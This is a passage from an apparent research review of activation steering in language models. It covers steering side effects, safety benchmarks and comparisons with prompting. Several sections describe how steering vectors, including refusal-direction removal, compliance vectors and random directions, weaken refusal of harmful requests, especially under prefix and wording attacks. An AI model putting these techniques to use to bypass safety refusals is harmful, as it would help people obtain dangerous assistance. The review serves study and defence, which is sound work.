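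Each cell of the table gives the effect of steering one behaviour, i, on another behaviour, j. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for j across the five strengths. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range:

effect of i on j = width of the range × average slope of j's score

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for j are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 and the width is 4, so the cell contains 0.4, the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive. A developer who starts from the unsteered model and steers in one direction would see about half of that change.

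Some slopes will differ from zero by chance, so Ong and colleagues counted a side effect as real only if it passed a statistical test designed to keep false discoveries below 5% of the total. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

### Many side effects with one main pattern

By this test, 33% of the possible side effects were real in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. The average vector changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides the intended one. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its score for initiative (suggestions the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. Steering it to write more secure code raised the same score by 0.92 points.

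The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine. Some behaviours are apparently easy to disturb whichever vector is used. The behaviour affected, taken alone, accounted for 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the vector alone accounted for 5–15%.

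A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each table. It assigns a number a to each vector and a number b to each affected behaviour, and predicts each cell by multiplying the two. For example, if the initiative vector has a = 2 and the use of examples has b = 0.3, the predicted side effect is 0.6. The best-fitting numbers describe an axis from terse to elaborate answers. Steering towards one elaborate behaviour tends to increase others, such as initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce punchiness and minimal answers.

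Ong and colleagues also estimated how many independent patterns the tables contain. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance that the patterns explain, the effective number is

n = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Two equally important patterns give n = 2, and ten give n = 10. The researchers first rescaled the columns so that easily disturbed behaviours would not dominate, and obtained 4.6 to 4.9 patterns. Randomly shuffled tables gave 23 to 26. (The 64% comes from the tables without this rescaling, where n is only about 2.3.)

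The axis might merely reflect answer length. Vectors that lengthened answers most also had the highest values of a, with a correlation of at least 0.93, and LLM judges may reward long answers. Ong and colleagues estimated how length affects each score in unsteered answers and corrected for it. The axis remained, and its share rose slightly, to 71–76%. This suggests that steering changed the content of answers, not just their length, although a correction based on unsteered answers may not fully work for steered ones. In unsteered answers, the main pattern shared by the scores explained only 9–10% of the variance, so the scores don't all measure the same thing either.

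The judge's reliability is less certain. A second LLM judge from another model family ranked answers almost identically. However, when one of the researchers corrected ratings drafted by a language model, without seeing the judge's scores, the corrected ratings agreed well with the judge's on only four of 15 behaviours. It is therefore clearer that steering has widespread side effects than what any particular score means.

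Controlling how elaborate the answers are would not remove all these side effects, because in about half of the cells with a real side effect, most of the effect lay outside the main axis. For four core safety behaviours, the axis accounted for about 60% of the squared side effects in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 41–43% in the Gemma models.

### Pairs with opposite side effects

In Gemma-3-4B, the effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure has the opposite sign to the effect of steering uncertainty disclosure on thoroughness. Among pairs of behaviours that affect each other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, both signs reappeared in both halves for 95–100% of these pairs, so noise is not a good explanation.

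No symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine similarity, can predict such a pair, because it must make the same prediction for both cells.

A tiny network shows how opposite effects can arise. Suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero. The next few layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). If the first number then determines A and the second determines B, steering A raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5.

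Asymmetry only partly explains why similarity predicts side effects poorly. Even if 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get one of the two signs right in each of those pairs, and so predict up to 87% of all the signs correctly. Yet the similarity measures that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusal. The measures must also leave out something about how the later layers use the vector.

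### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information from ordinary, unsteered answers. They recorded activations at two layers while each model wrote between 1,288 and 2,039 answers. From these data they fitted a matrix W, which predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the injection layer. They also fitted a probe r for each behaviour, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast is

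predicted effect of i on j = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

The matrix W carries the steering vector v forward, and the probe measures how far the result, Wv, points towards the other behaviour. In the tiny network, Wv is (1, 0.5) for A and the probe for B is (0, 1), so the forecast effect of A on B is 0.5. For the effect of B on A, Wv is (−0.5, 1) and the probe is (1, 0), so the forecast is −0.5. The two forecasts can differ because each uses the steering vector of the steered behaviour and the probe of the affected one.

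The researchers tested the method on 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90–97% for the side effects in this group that were actually among the largest. But the group contained only 18–23% of the largest side effects, so a developer who tested only those behaviours would miss most of the largest side effects.

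Cosine similarity did almost as well on direction, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking all of a new vector's side effects. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity. The new method also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector. A list of the behaviours that other vectors usually disturb identified the largest side effects more accurately than either method.

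Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and replaced the predicted activation change with the real one, the rank correlation was still only 0.33–0.45. When they refitted the probes using measured side effects, it rose to 0.65–0.70 on vectors left out of the fitting. The steered activations therefore contain much information about side effects that probes trained on ordinary text miss. However, refitting requires the resource-intensive measurements that the forecast was supposed to avoid.

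### Why weak steering may not be a bargain

The side effects in Ong's tables appear systematic, whereas Wolf and colleagues assumed random noise for unrelated factual questions. Random positive and negative slopes would mostly cancel over 96 prompts, and nobody could forecast their signs. This difference weakens the case for steering moderately. In the theorem, halving a low steering strength roughly halves the benefit but cuts the side effect to a quarter. The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured grew roughly in a straight line, so halving the strength would roughly halve them too. Among the real side effects, a statistical test rejected a straight line for 12–23% of prompts, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was usually small. A developer who halved the added empathy would therefore get about half as much unwanted initiative, so the trade-off would be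 no better.

### Side effects on nine aspects of safety

Many of the 67 behaviours are matters of style. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on safety. They used 18 datasets, grouped into nine "perspectives", to test Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Five of the perspectives served as steering targets:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreement with toxic statements about a group
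- implicit bias, such as stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions
- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer conflicts with the text supplied
- extrinsic hallucination, where the model invents facts

The other four were social behaviours (such as sycophancy), reasoning, epistemic integrity (such as not altering a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it) and normative judgement (everyday morality and political views).

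The researchers compared five steering methods. DIM uses directional ablation to remove a difference-of-means direction. ACE does the same, but then sets the activation along that direction to its average level on examples without the trait. CAA is Contrastive Activation Addition. PCA adds the direction along which activations vary most. LAT adds similar directions at several layers, but calculates them from differences between random pairs of activations.

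Siu and colleagues tried to reduce bias and hallucination, but they tried to remove refusal rather than increase it, partly because strengthening the refusal direction tends to make models refuse everything. The refusal results therefore describe the side effects of a jailbreak, which most developers would not want.

They summarised each experiment with two numbers. If y is a test score between 0 and 1,

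effectiveness = average of (y after − y before) / (1 − y before), over the target tests

entanglement = √[average of (y after − y before)², over all other tests]

Entanglement here refers to behaviours, not representations. Suppose steering against bias raises the score on a bias test from 0.80 to 0.84. This closes 0.04 of the 0.20 gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 20%. Scores on four other tests change by −0.10, −0.02, 0 and +0.02. Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change, which is 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the drop of 0.10, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

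Removing refusal was the easiest task. DIM and ACE exceeded 50% effectiveness in Llama and Qwen, whereas no method reached 20% at reducing bias. Steering hardly changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma or Qwen, but CAA and PCA raised Llama's accuracy by about half its starting level.

The table below shows side effects averaged over methods and models. Each cell gives entanglement in percentage points, then the share of the squared change that was harmful. The figures exclude political views because a shift in either direction isn't counted as harmful.

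| Affected perspective | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
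| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, and reasoning and refusal changed least. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Removing refusal worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. Llama became much worse at answering moral dilemmas and agreed much more with toxic statements, while Qwen hardly changed on either. Removing refusal also changed epistemic integrity, mostly for the better.

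Across the whole study, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared change. Of 990 changes, 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, but the harmful ones tended to be larger. The jailbreaks also strongly influence the 84.3% figure. If each cell in the table counts equally, removing refusal accounts for about 72% of all the squared change. Without it, the harmful share would still be about 78%.

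The shifts in political views were less predictable. Siu and colleagues asked each model to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Across all the hallucination experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% leftwards to 25% rightwards. But in the standard experiments, 35% of Gemma's answers and 67% of Llama's were not valid choices, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two option letters instead. These probabilities may not match what a steered model would write about politics.

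Two methods with the same aim could also have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, whereas CAA increased it. When they steered Llama towards better moral judgement, ACE and CAA improved it and reduced intrinsic hallucination, but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* similarly found that the ranking of methods depended on which side effect was measured. Developers should therefore be wary of choosing a method by its average score, especially if a particular side effect would be unacceptable.

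### Filters and conditional steering

Siu and colleagues compared two ways to limit side effects. The simpler one is a filter that rejects a vector before use if it changes the model's ordinary answers too much. They measured the change with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They ran each candidate vector on harmless instructions and discarded it if the average divergence at the next token was above 0.1. If a model gives the more likely of two tokens a probability of 90%, this limit would allow steering to lower it to 75% but not to 70%.

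Without the filter, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. No DIM vector for removing refusal from Gemma-2-2B passed the filter, although DIM worked well there without it.

*Conditional steering* applies the steering vector only when the input resembles a chosen type. Researchers choose a condition vector and a threshold that separate the target prompts from ordinary instructions. For each new prompt, the software calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the condition vector, and steers only if the result falls on the same side of the threshold as the target prompts. A vector that removes refusal could then act on dangerous requests without affecting a question about cooking.

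For refusal, this was about as effective as steering without the filter, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three options and added only minor side effects. But steering Llama this way against intrinsic hallucination still made it answer more harmful requests, become much more biased and do worse on moral dilemmas.

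Conditional steering did worst on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bias questions resembling ordinary instructions, which makes the condition trigger too often. Their calibration results make this doubtful for some models. They report an *F1 score* for each condition, which is 1 if it catches every target prompt with no false alarms. In Llama, the conditions for implicit bias scored 0.96–0.97, better than all five conditions for extrinsic hallucination, which scored 0.71–0.94. It seems more likely that the conditions detect the multiple-choice format. The bias tests and several others are multiple-choice, but the ordinary instructions used for calibration are not. A condition that only detected this format would therefore score very well in calibration, then trigger on questions about morality or reasoning. Calibrating on unrelated multiple-choice questions would be an easy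 way to check.

Even a perfect condition could still leave side effects in the answers that are steered. *SteeringSafety* would miss these because it tests for side effects on different prompts from the target behaviour, so a condition that never triggered on those prompts would reduce entanglement to zero. The design of Ong and colleagues can detect them because it scores all 67 behaviours on the same answers.

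### Bias steering before and after fine-tuning

The effect of a steering vector can also depend on how much training the model has had. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and in fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

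An overall bias score may not show this difference. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something unrelated. If the bias score is the share of stereotypes among the stereotyped and opposite completions, it starts at 62.5%. The score falls to 50% if steering changes the counts to 40, 40 and 20. It also falls to 50% if steering changes them to 50, 50 and 0, although the model still produces as many stereotypes as before.

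Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic* (spread mainly along a few directions), so that unrelated behaviours become harder to separate. This is a hypothesis about representations, while their main finding is about outputs. Nearly all chatbots are fine-tuned, so a vector that works cleanly in a pretrained model may not work the same way in a chatbot built from it.

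*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Steering vectors reduced racial, gender, socioeconomic and age bias on several benchmarks with little loss of overall performance, and vectors built from one dataset also worked on others. This is compatible with the results of Siu and colleagues, who also found little damage to reasoning. A vector can leave general ability intact and still make a model more sycophantic, so a standard test of knowledge or reasoning cannot rule out side effects.

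### Superposition and other possible causes

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may explain their results, but call this a "candidate hypothesis". To confirm it, researchers would have to identify the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector acts on them. The study measured only behaviour, so it could not do this.

The measurements of Ong and colleagues count against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, in which unrelated concepts overlap by accident. Accidental overlaps should produce many small, scattered side effects, but one axis dominated the tables and random vectors had almost no effect. Superposition could still be responsible if models give related behaviours similar directions, but then the relationship between the behaviours would explain most of the side effects.

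Contaminated examples might explain the main axis just as well. A prompt that encourages initiative, analogies or thoroughness usually requires more content than one that suppresses them. If so, many of the vectors would share a component that makes the model write more, and the vectors that lengthened answers most would have the largest effects along the axis, as they did. Ong and colleagues could test this by repeating the measurements with vectors built from pairs of prompts that require equally elaborate answers.

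A third possibility is that the pattern comes from correlations in the training text, such as the one between long answers and unrequested suggestions. Unsteered answers should then show the same pattern, but their main pattern was much weaker and correlated only slightly with the steering axis (0.05–0.27). This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a chatbot's ordinary answers to a fixed set of prompts vary much less than the text it learned from.

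The models in the two large studies have 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and Siu and colleagues limited written answers to 64 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Larger models might separate behaviours more cleanly, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model had more side effects than the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers could also steer the larger model harder before its text broke down, so the difference may reflect stronger steering as well as size.

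## How steering for harmless traits changes refusal of harmful requests

Li and colleagues studied whether steering a model towards traits such as openness or self-awareness makes it more willing to help with fraud or harassment. They built nine difference-of-means vectors for each of six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o mini judged each answer safe, harmful or incomprehensible, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of comprehensible answers that were harmful. The researchers then repeated the test with two simple attacks, each of which adds a fixed text to the request. The prefix attack tells the model how to begin its answer, and the wording attack limits which words it may use.

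### How much compliance changes

Without an attack, steering typically changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack, increases often exceeded 30 points, and changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But steering towards self-awareness also raised it, while steering towards coordination with other AIs lowered it. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed these effects.

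Two members of the team, Li and Kasneci (2026), later measured the effect at several strengths in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They used vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the average change in compliance, in percentage points, first without an attack and then with the wording attack.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
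|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +0.4 / −17.0 | −0.3 / −8.9 | −0.3 / +13.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.3 / −9.6 | −0.4 / −4.6 | −0.4 / +1.9 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 / +13.5 | +0.6 / +8.9 | +0.4 / +6.0 |
| 1.0 | +0.6 / +24.1 | +1.4 / +21.4 | +8.0 / +26.5 |
| 1.5 | +2.0 / +27.3 | +5.2 / +33.0 | +24.4 / +36.7 |

A developer who tested the steered Qwen models only with plain harmful requests would therefore see almost no problem.

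These numbers also cast doubt on the most striking example in the original paper. According to a figure caption, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised compliance from 4% to 42% without an attack, and to 80% with one. But Li and colleagues report that the average change for this model without an attack, over all traits and strengths, was only 3.3 points. In the follow-up, three vectors including self-awareness raised the rate by an average of 5.2 points at the highest strength. If the unsteered rate was 4%, self-awareness could have raised it by at most about 24 points. The two studies used different judges, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the 42% is either an extreme case or includes an attack.

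General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the extra compliance. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, mostly changed by less than five points, though it shifted by up to 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The results on a trivia test are less convincing because all four Qwen models scored the same to the first decimal place with and without steering, which would be surprising if steering was switched on.

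### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A vector that points partly against the refusal direction should weaken refusal, and one that points partly along it should strengthen refusal. To test this, they summarised each vector's effect as a slope:

slope = (compliance rate at strength 1.5 − compliance rate at strength −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the slope from each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table shows R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line explains. The last column gives the result of a further test, in which they removed the part of each vector that overlaps with the refusal direction.

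| Model | R², no attack | R², prefix attack | R², wording attack | Reduction in effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

Under the prefix attack, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in compliance in five of the six models. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, fitted the pattern well under the other attack. In every case except Qwen2.5-3B under the prefix attack, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised compliance more.

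These correlations are strong, but each line was fitted to only nine vectors. The similarities also fell into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line through two well-separated groups can have a high R² even if similarity predicts little within each group.

The fitted lines were steeper for larger models. Under the prefix attack, lowering a vector's similarity by 0.1 raised predicted compliance at strength 1.5 by about 5 points in Llama-2-7B and 29 points in Qwen2.5-32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this similarity. The steeper lines might instead reflect longer vectors in the larger models, since the researchers did not rescale them. Li and Kasneci halved the strength for Qwen2.5-14B when training their own method because that model's activations were larger at the chosen layer.

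Vectors that protect a model against attacks can also make it refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed along the refusal direction, and steering with it sharply increased these *false refusals*. Its apparent gain in safety therefore came at least partly from a greater tendency to refuse any request. Steering towards self-awareness reduced false refusals.

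### Removing the part that overlaps

A correlation can't show that the overlap causes the change in compliance, so Li and colleagues used directional ablation to remove the overlap from each vector before steering. This reduced the average change in compliance by only 11–25%, depending on the model, which suggests that the overlap doesn't cause most of the effect. For Qwen2.5-14B under the prefix attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

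How can similarity predict the effect so well if removing it achieves so little? Suppose refusal depends weakly on the standard refusal direction and strongly on another one at right angles to it, so that steering changes compliance by

−(2x + 8y)

where x and y measure how far the vector extends along the two directions. If x and y happen to be equal in all nine vectors, the change is −10x, and x predicts it perfectly. But removing x leaves −8y, which is 80% of the effect. In this example the overlap is a real cause, but a minor one, and it predicts well mainly because it accompanies a bigger one.

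Li and colleagues similarly suggest that refusal depends on several directions. They also suggest that later layers recreate the overlap after researchers remove it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) provides separate evidence that such directions matter, because removing rejection-related directions from a steering vector increased compliance with harmful requests.

Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to look for a better direction to remove. They aimed to keep refusal-related words as likely on harmful requests as they were without steering. The method must also preserve the steered model's answers on the intended trait and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives compliance at strength 1, averaged over three traits and seven conditions (six attacks and no attack).

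| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought compliance with harmful requests back to roughly the unsteered level or below, including under three kinds of attack not used in training. The vectors still had 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model, and false refusals rose by at most about three points above the unsteered level. Removing two, four or eight directions instead of one did not give a better balance. Steering towards these traits therefore does not have to make a model less safe.

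Li and Kasneci infer that the original vectors contained a separable component that damaged safety. But their method could also work by adding a push towards refusal. For example, suppose a vector is (4, 0), where the first number is the trait and the second is a push towards refusal. Removing the direction (0.28, −0.96) gives about (3.7, 1.1), which keeps most of the effect on the trait but now promotes refusal, which the original vector didn't affect. This can't be the whole explanation, because such a vector would weaken refusal at negative strengths, while in Qwen2.5-7B average compliance fell below the unsteered level at both positive and negative strengths.

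### Steering for compliance and for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer steers a model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it text. They tested two steering vectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The compliance vector, meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The other vector, which made models answer in JSON (a structured data format), was the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a request for JSON.

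The compliance and JSON vectors both had their intended effects. In Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%. But the compliance vector also raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, without any attack. This is not very surprising, because the vector was built by contrasting refusal with compliance, and nothing in its examples limited its effect to harmless requests.

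More surprisingly, steering Llama-2-7B towards JSON raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's answers, compliance rose from 77% to 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers used only 50 requests. One of the increases with JSON steering, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two extra answers.

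Xiong and colleagues think steering causes these failures by changing the first few words of the answer. Safety training may mostly teach a model to begin with a refusal, and if it begins differently, it tends to go on to answer. They found that steering changed the models' next-token probabilities most at the start of the answer. Their explanation also fits the earlier finding that making Llama-3-8B begin with "Here" prevented most of its refusals.

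If this is right, the JSON vector could reduce refusals without overlapping with the refusal direction, because a JSON answer usually begins with a bracket instead of "I'm sorry". The large early differences don't prove this explanation, since a JSON vector is supposed to change how answers begin. A better test would be to start steering only after the first ten tokens and see whether refusals return.

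The researchers also argue that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations, about 60% of the harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector. This is weak evidence because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances.

Changing the examples used to build the compliance vector removed most of the increase in harmful compliance that it had caused in Llama-3-8B. The new set contained 50 harmless requests with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests with refusals. Without an attack, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests with the new vector, 36% with the old one and 4% without steering. Under the automated attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively.

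The repair clearly protected refusal, but it is less clear that the new vector still did anything useful. Llama-3-8B refused 2 of 100 harmless requests before steering, 1 with the new vector and 0 with the old one. Gemma-7B, which refused 18% of harmless requests, would have been a much better test, but the researchers tried the repair only on Llama-3-8B.

### Random vectors and unrelated concepts

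*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. Before steering, none of the tested models complied with any of the 100 harmful requests. Random vectors raised average compliance to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Sparse autoencoder directions also averaged 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 817 of the 1,000 tested made the model comply with at least one request. Some of the most harmful directions had innocent labels, such as "brand identity". A direction that worked on one request usually failed on others, so testing a vector on a few harmful requests is weak evidence of how it affects the rest.

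The 30 most harmful of these directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction, so they probably did not reduce refusal by pushing directly against it. But the vectors were 50–75% as long as a typical activation, and adding vectors this large may disrupt the computation that leads to refusal, whatever their direction. Ong and colleagues found that random vectors had almost no effect on Gemma-3-4B, but they normally steered that model with vectors at most 6% as long as a typical activation.

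This kind of disruption might also explain why Llama-3.1-8B complied more under the wording attack at both positive and negative strengths. If the vectors simply overlapped with the refusal direction, positive and negative strengths should have opposite effects. However, the figures are averages over three vectors, and the model complied so rarely before steering that its compliance had little room to fall. The average could therefore rise at both positive and negative strengths if the vectors overlapped with the refusal direction in opposite ways.

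### The dispute over similarity to the refusal direction

Ong and colleagues, who measured side effects on 67 behaviours, found no support for the overlap explanation, under which vectors more similar to the refusal direction should raise refusal scores more. The correlations between similarity and the increase in refusal score were slightly negative (−0.22 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B). These may be chance deviations from zero, but the 95% confidence intervals exclude correlations above 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, respectively.

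Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, and Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 in the expected direction even without an attack, so neither the choice of models nor the use of attacks explains the disagreement. Several other differences between the studies could contribute to it.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they measured refusal. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to plainly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate "refusal strictness" from 1 to 4, with high scores for answers that decline, redirect or add heavy caveats. Only 16 of their 96 prompts were borderline-harmful, and some of those were safe questions that sound dangerous. The other 80 gave little reason to refuse. A vector that adds caveats to ordinary answers could therefore raise this score without preventing any harmful answers.

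Automatic judges meant to measure the same thing can give very different results. When Xiong and colleagues tested the unsteered Llama-3-8B on another set of harmful requests, its refusal rate was 25% according to one judge and 86% according to another. Steering with the compliance vector lowered these rates to 11% and 30%, respectively.

The two teams may also have meant different things by the refusal direction. Li and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests at many layers and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Ong and colleagues seem to have used their own steering vector for refusal strictness, which came from prompts that encourage or discourage refusal. Each of their correlations uses one vector fewer than the number that worked in that model, which suggests they left this one out. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones need not be the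 same as one that separates strict answers from lenient ones.

The steering vectors also differed. Li and colleagues' nine vectors all came from multiple-choice questions, mostly about an AI's attitudes or character, while the other team's covered a much wider range of behaviours. In the example with two directions, x predicted compliance perfectly because x and y were equal in every vector. In a more varied collection where x and y are unrelated but vary equally, the correlation would fall to about 0.24. The confidence intervals exclude 0.24 too, so variety alone can't explain the whole difference. The choice of layer may also contribute, since one team steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19 of 28 and the other at layer 13.

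A strongly negative similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction is a warning sign, but a similarity near zero doesn't mean the vector is safe. Developers can only find out whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests by testing it on such requests, with and without attacks.

The disagreement should be fairly easy to settle. Researchers could apply both sets of vectors for Qwen2.5-7B at both layers, measure compliance on the same harmful requests, and check which of the two refusal directions, if either, predicts the results.

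## Prompting and steering compared in the same tests

A developer choosing between a prompt and a steering vector wants the method that produces more of the intended behaviour with less damage. Separate papers can't show which method does this better, because they use different models, behaviours and judges. In the few benchmarks that run both methods on the same tasks, prompting has mostly performed better, though its lead has shrunk since researchers started training steering methods to imitate prompts.

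### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could work a given concept into the answers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder directions, so many are narrow topics. In an example of the format from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the user's question about how to make a cake comes after a prompt to include references to programming constructs.

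An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that gets 2 on all three has an overall score of 2, and lowering its relevance score to 1 reduces the overall score to 1.5.

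Prompting averaged 0.89. The best steering method, which learned its vector from examples, reached 0.54, while difference of means averaged 0.24 and sparse autoencoder directions 0.17. Yet difference of means was slightly better than a prompted model at recognising the concept in a text, which is another case of a direction that detected something well but controlled it badly.

Later methods did better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the sparse autoencoder directions, and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In AxBench, however, LoRA itself had scored only 0.62. Heyman and Vandeputte went past prompting with a method called A-PSR, which changes the activation of each token at every layer:

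h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly to add it at each token. If h·w + b is negative, nothing is added. The most successful version, A-PSR, learns all three by reproducing the activations that a prompt would cause. It scored 0.87 on the smaller Gemma, compared with 0.73 for prompting, and 1.12 on the larger one, compared with 1.08 for prompting. These were the highest scores on both models, though A-PSR was not the first method to beat prompting on this benchmark.

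A-PSR's lead came entirely from expressing the concept more. On the smaller model, its answers scored lower for relevance than the prompted answers (1.43 against 1.76). AxBench didn't measure what else the steering damaged, so we can't tell from its results whether the gain in concept expression is worth the loss in relevance.

### SteerScope

SteerScope, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026, measures much more. It covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the intended change and eleven measure side effects:

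- relevance, fluency and obedience to formatting instructions
- knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The last three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

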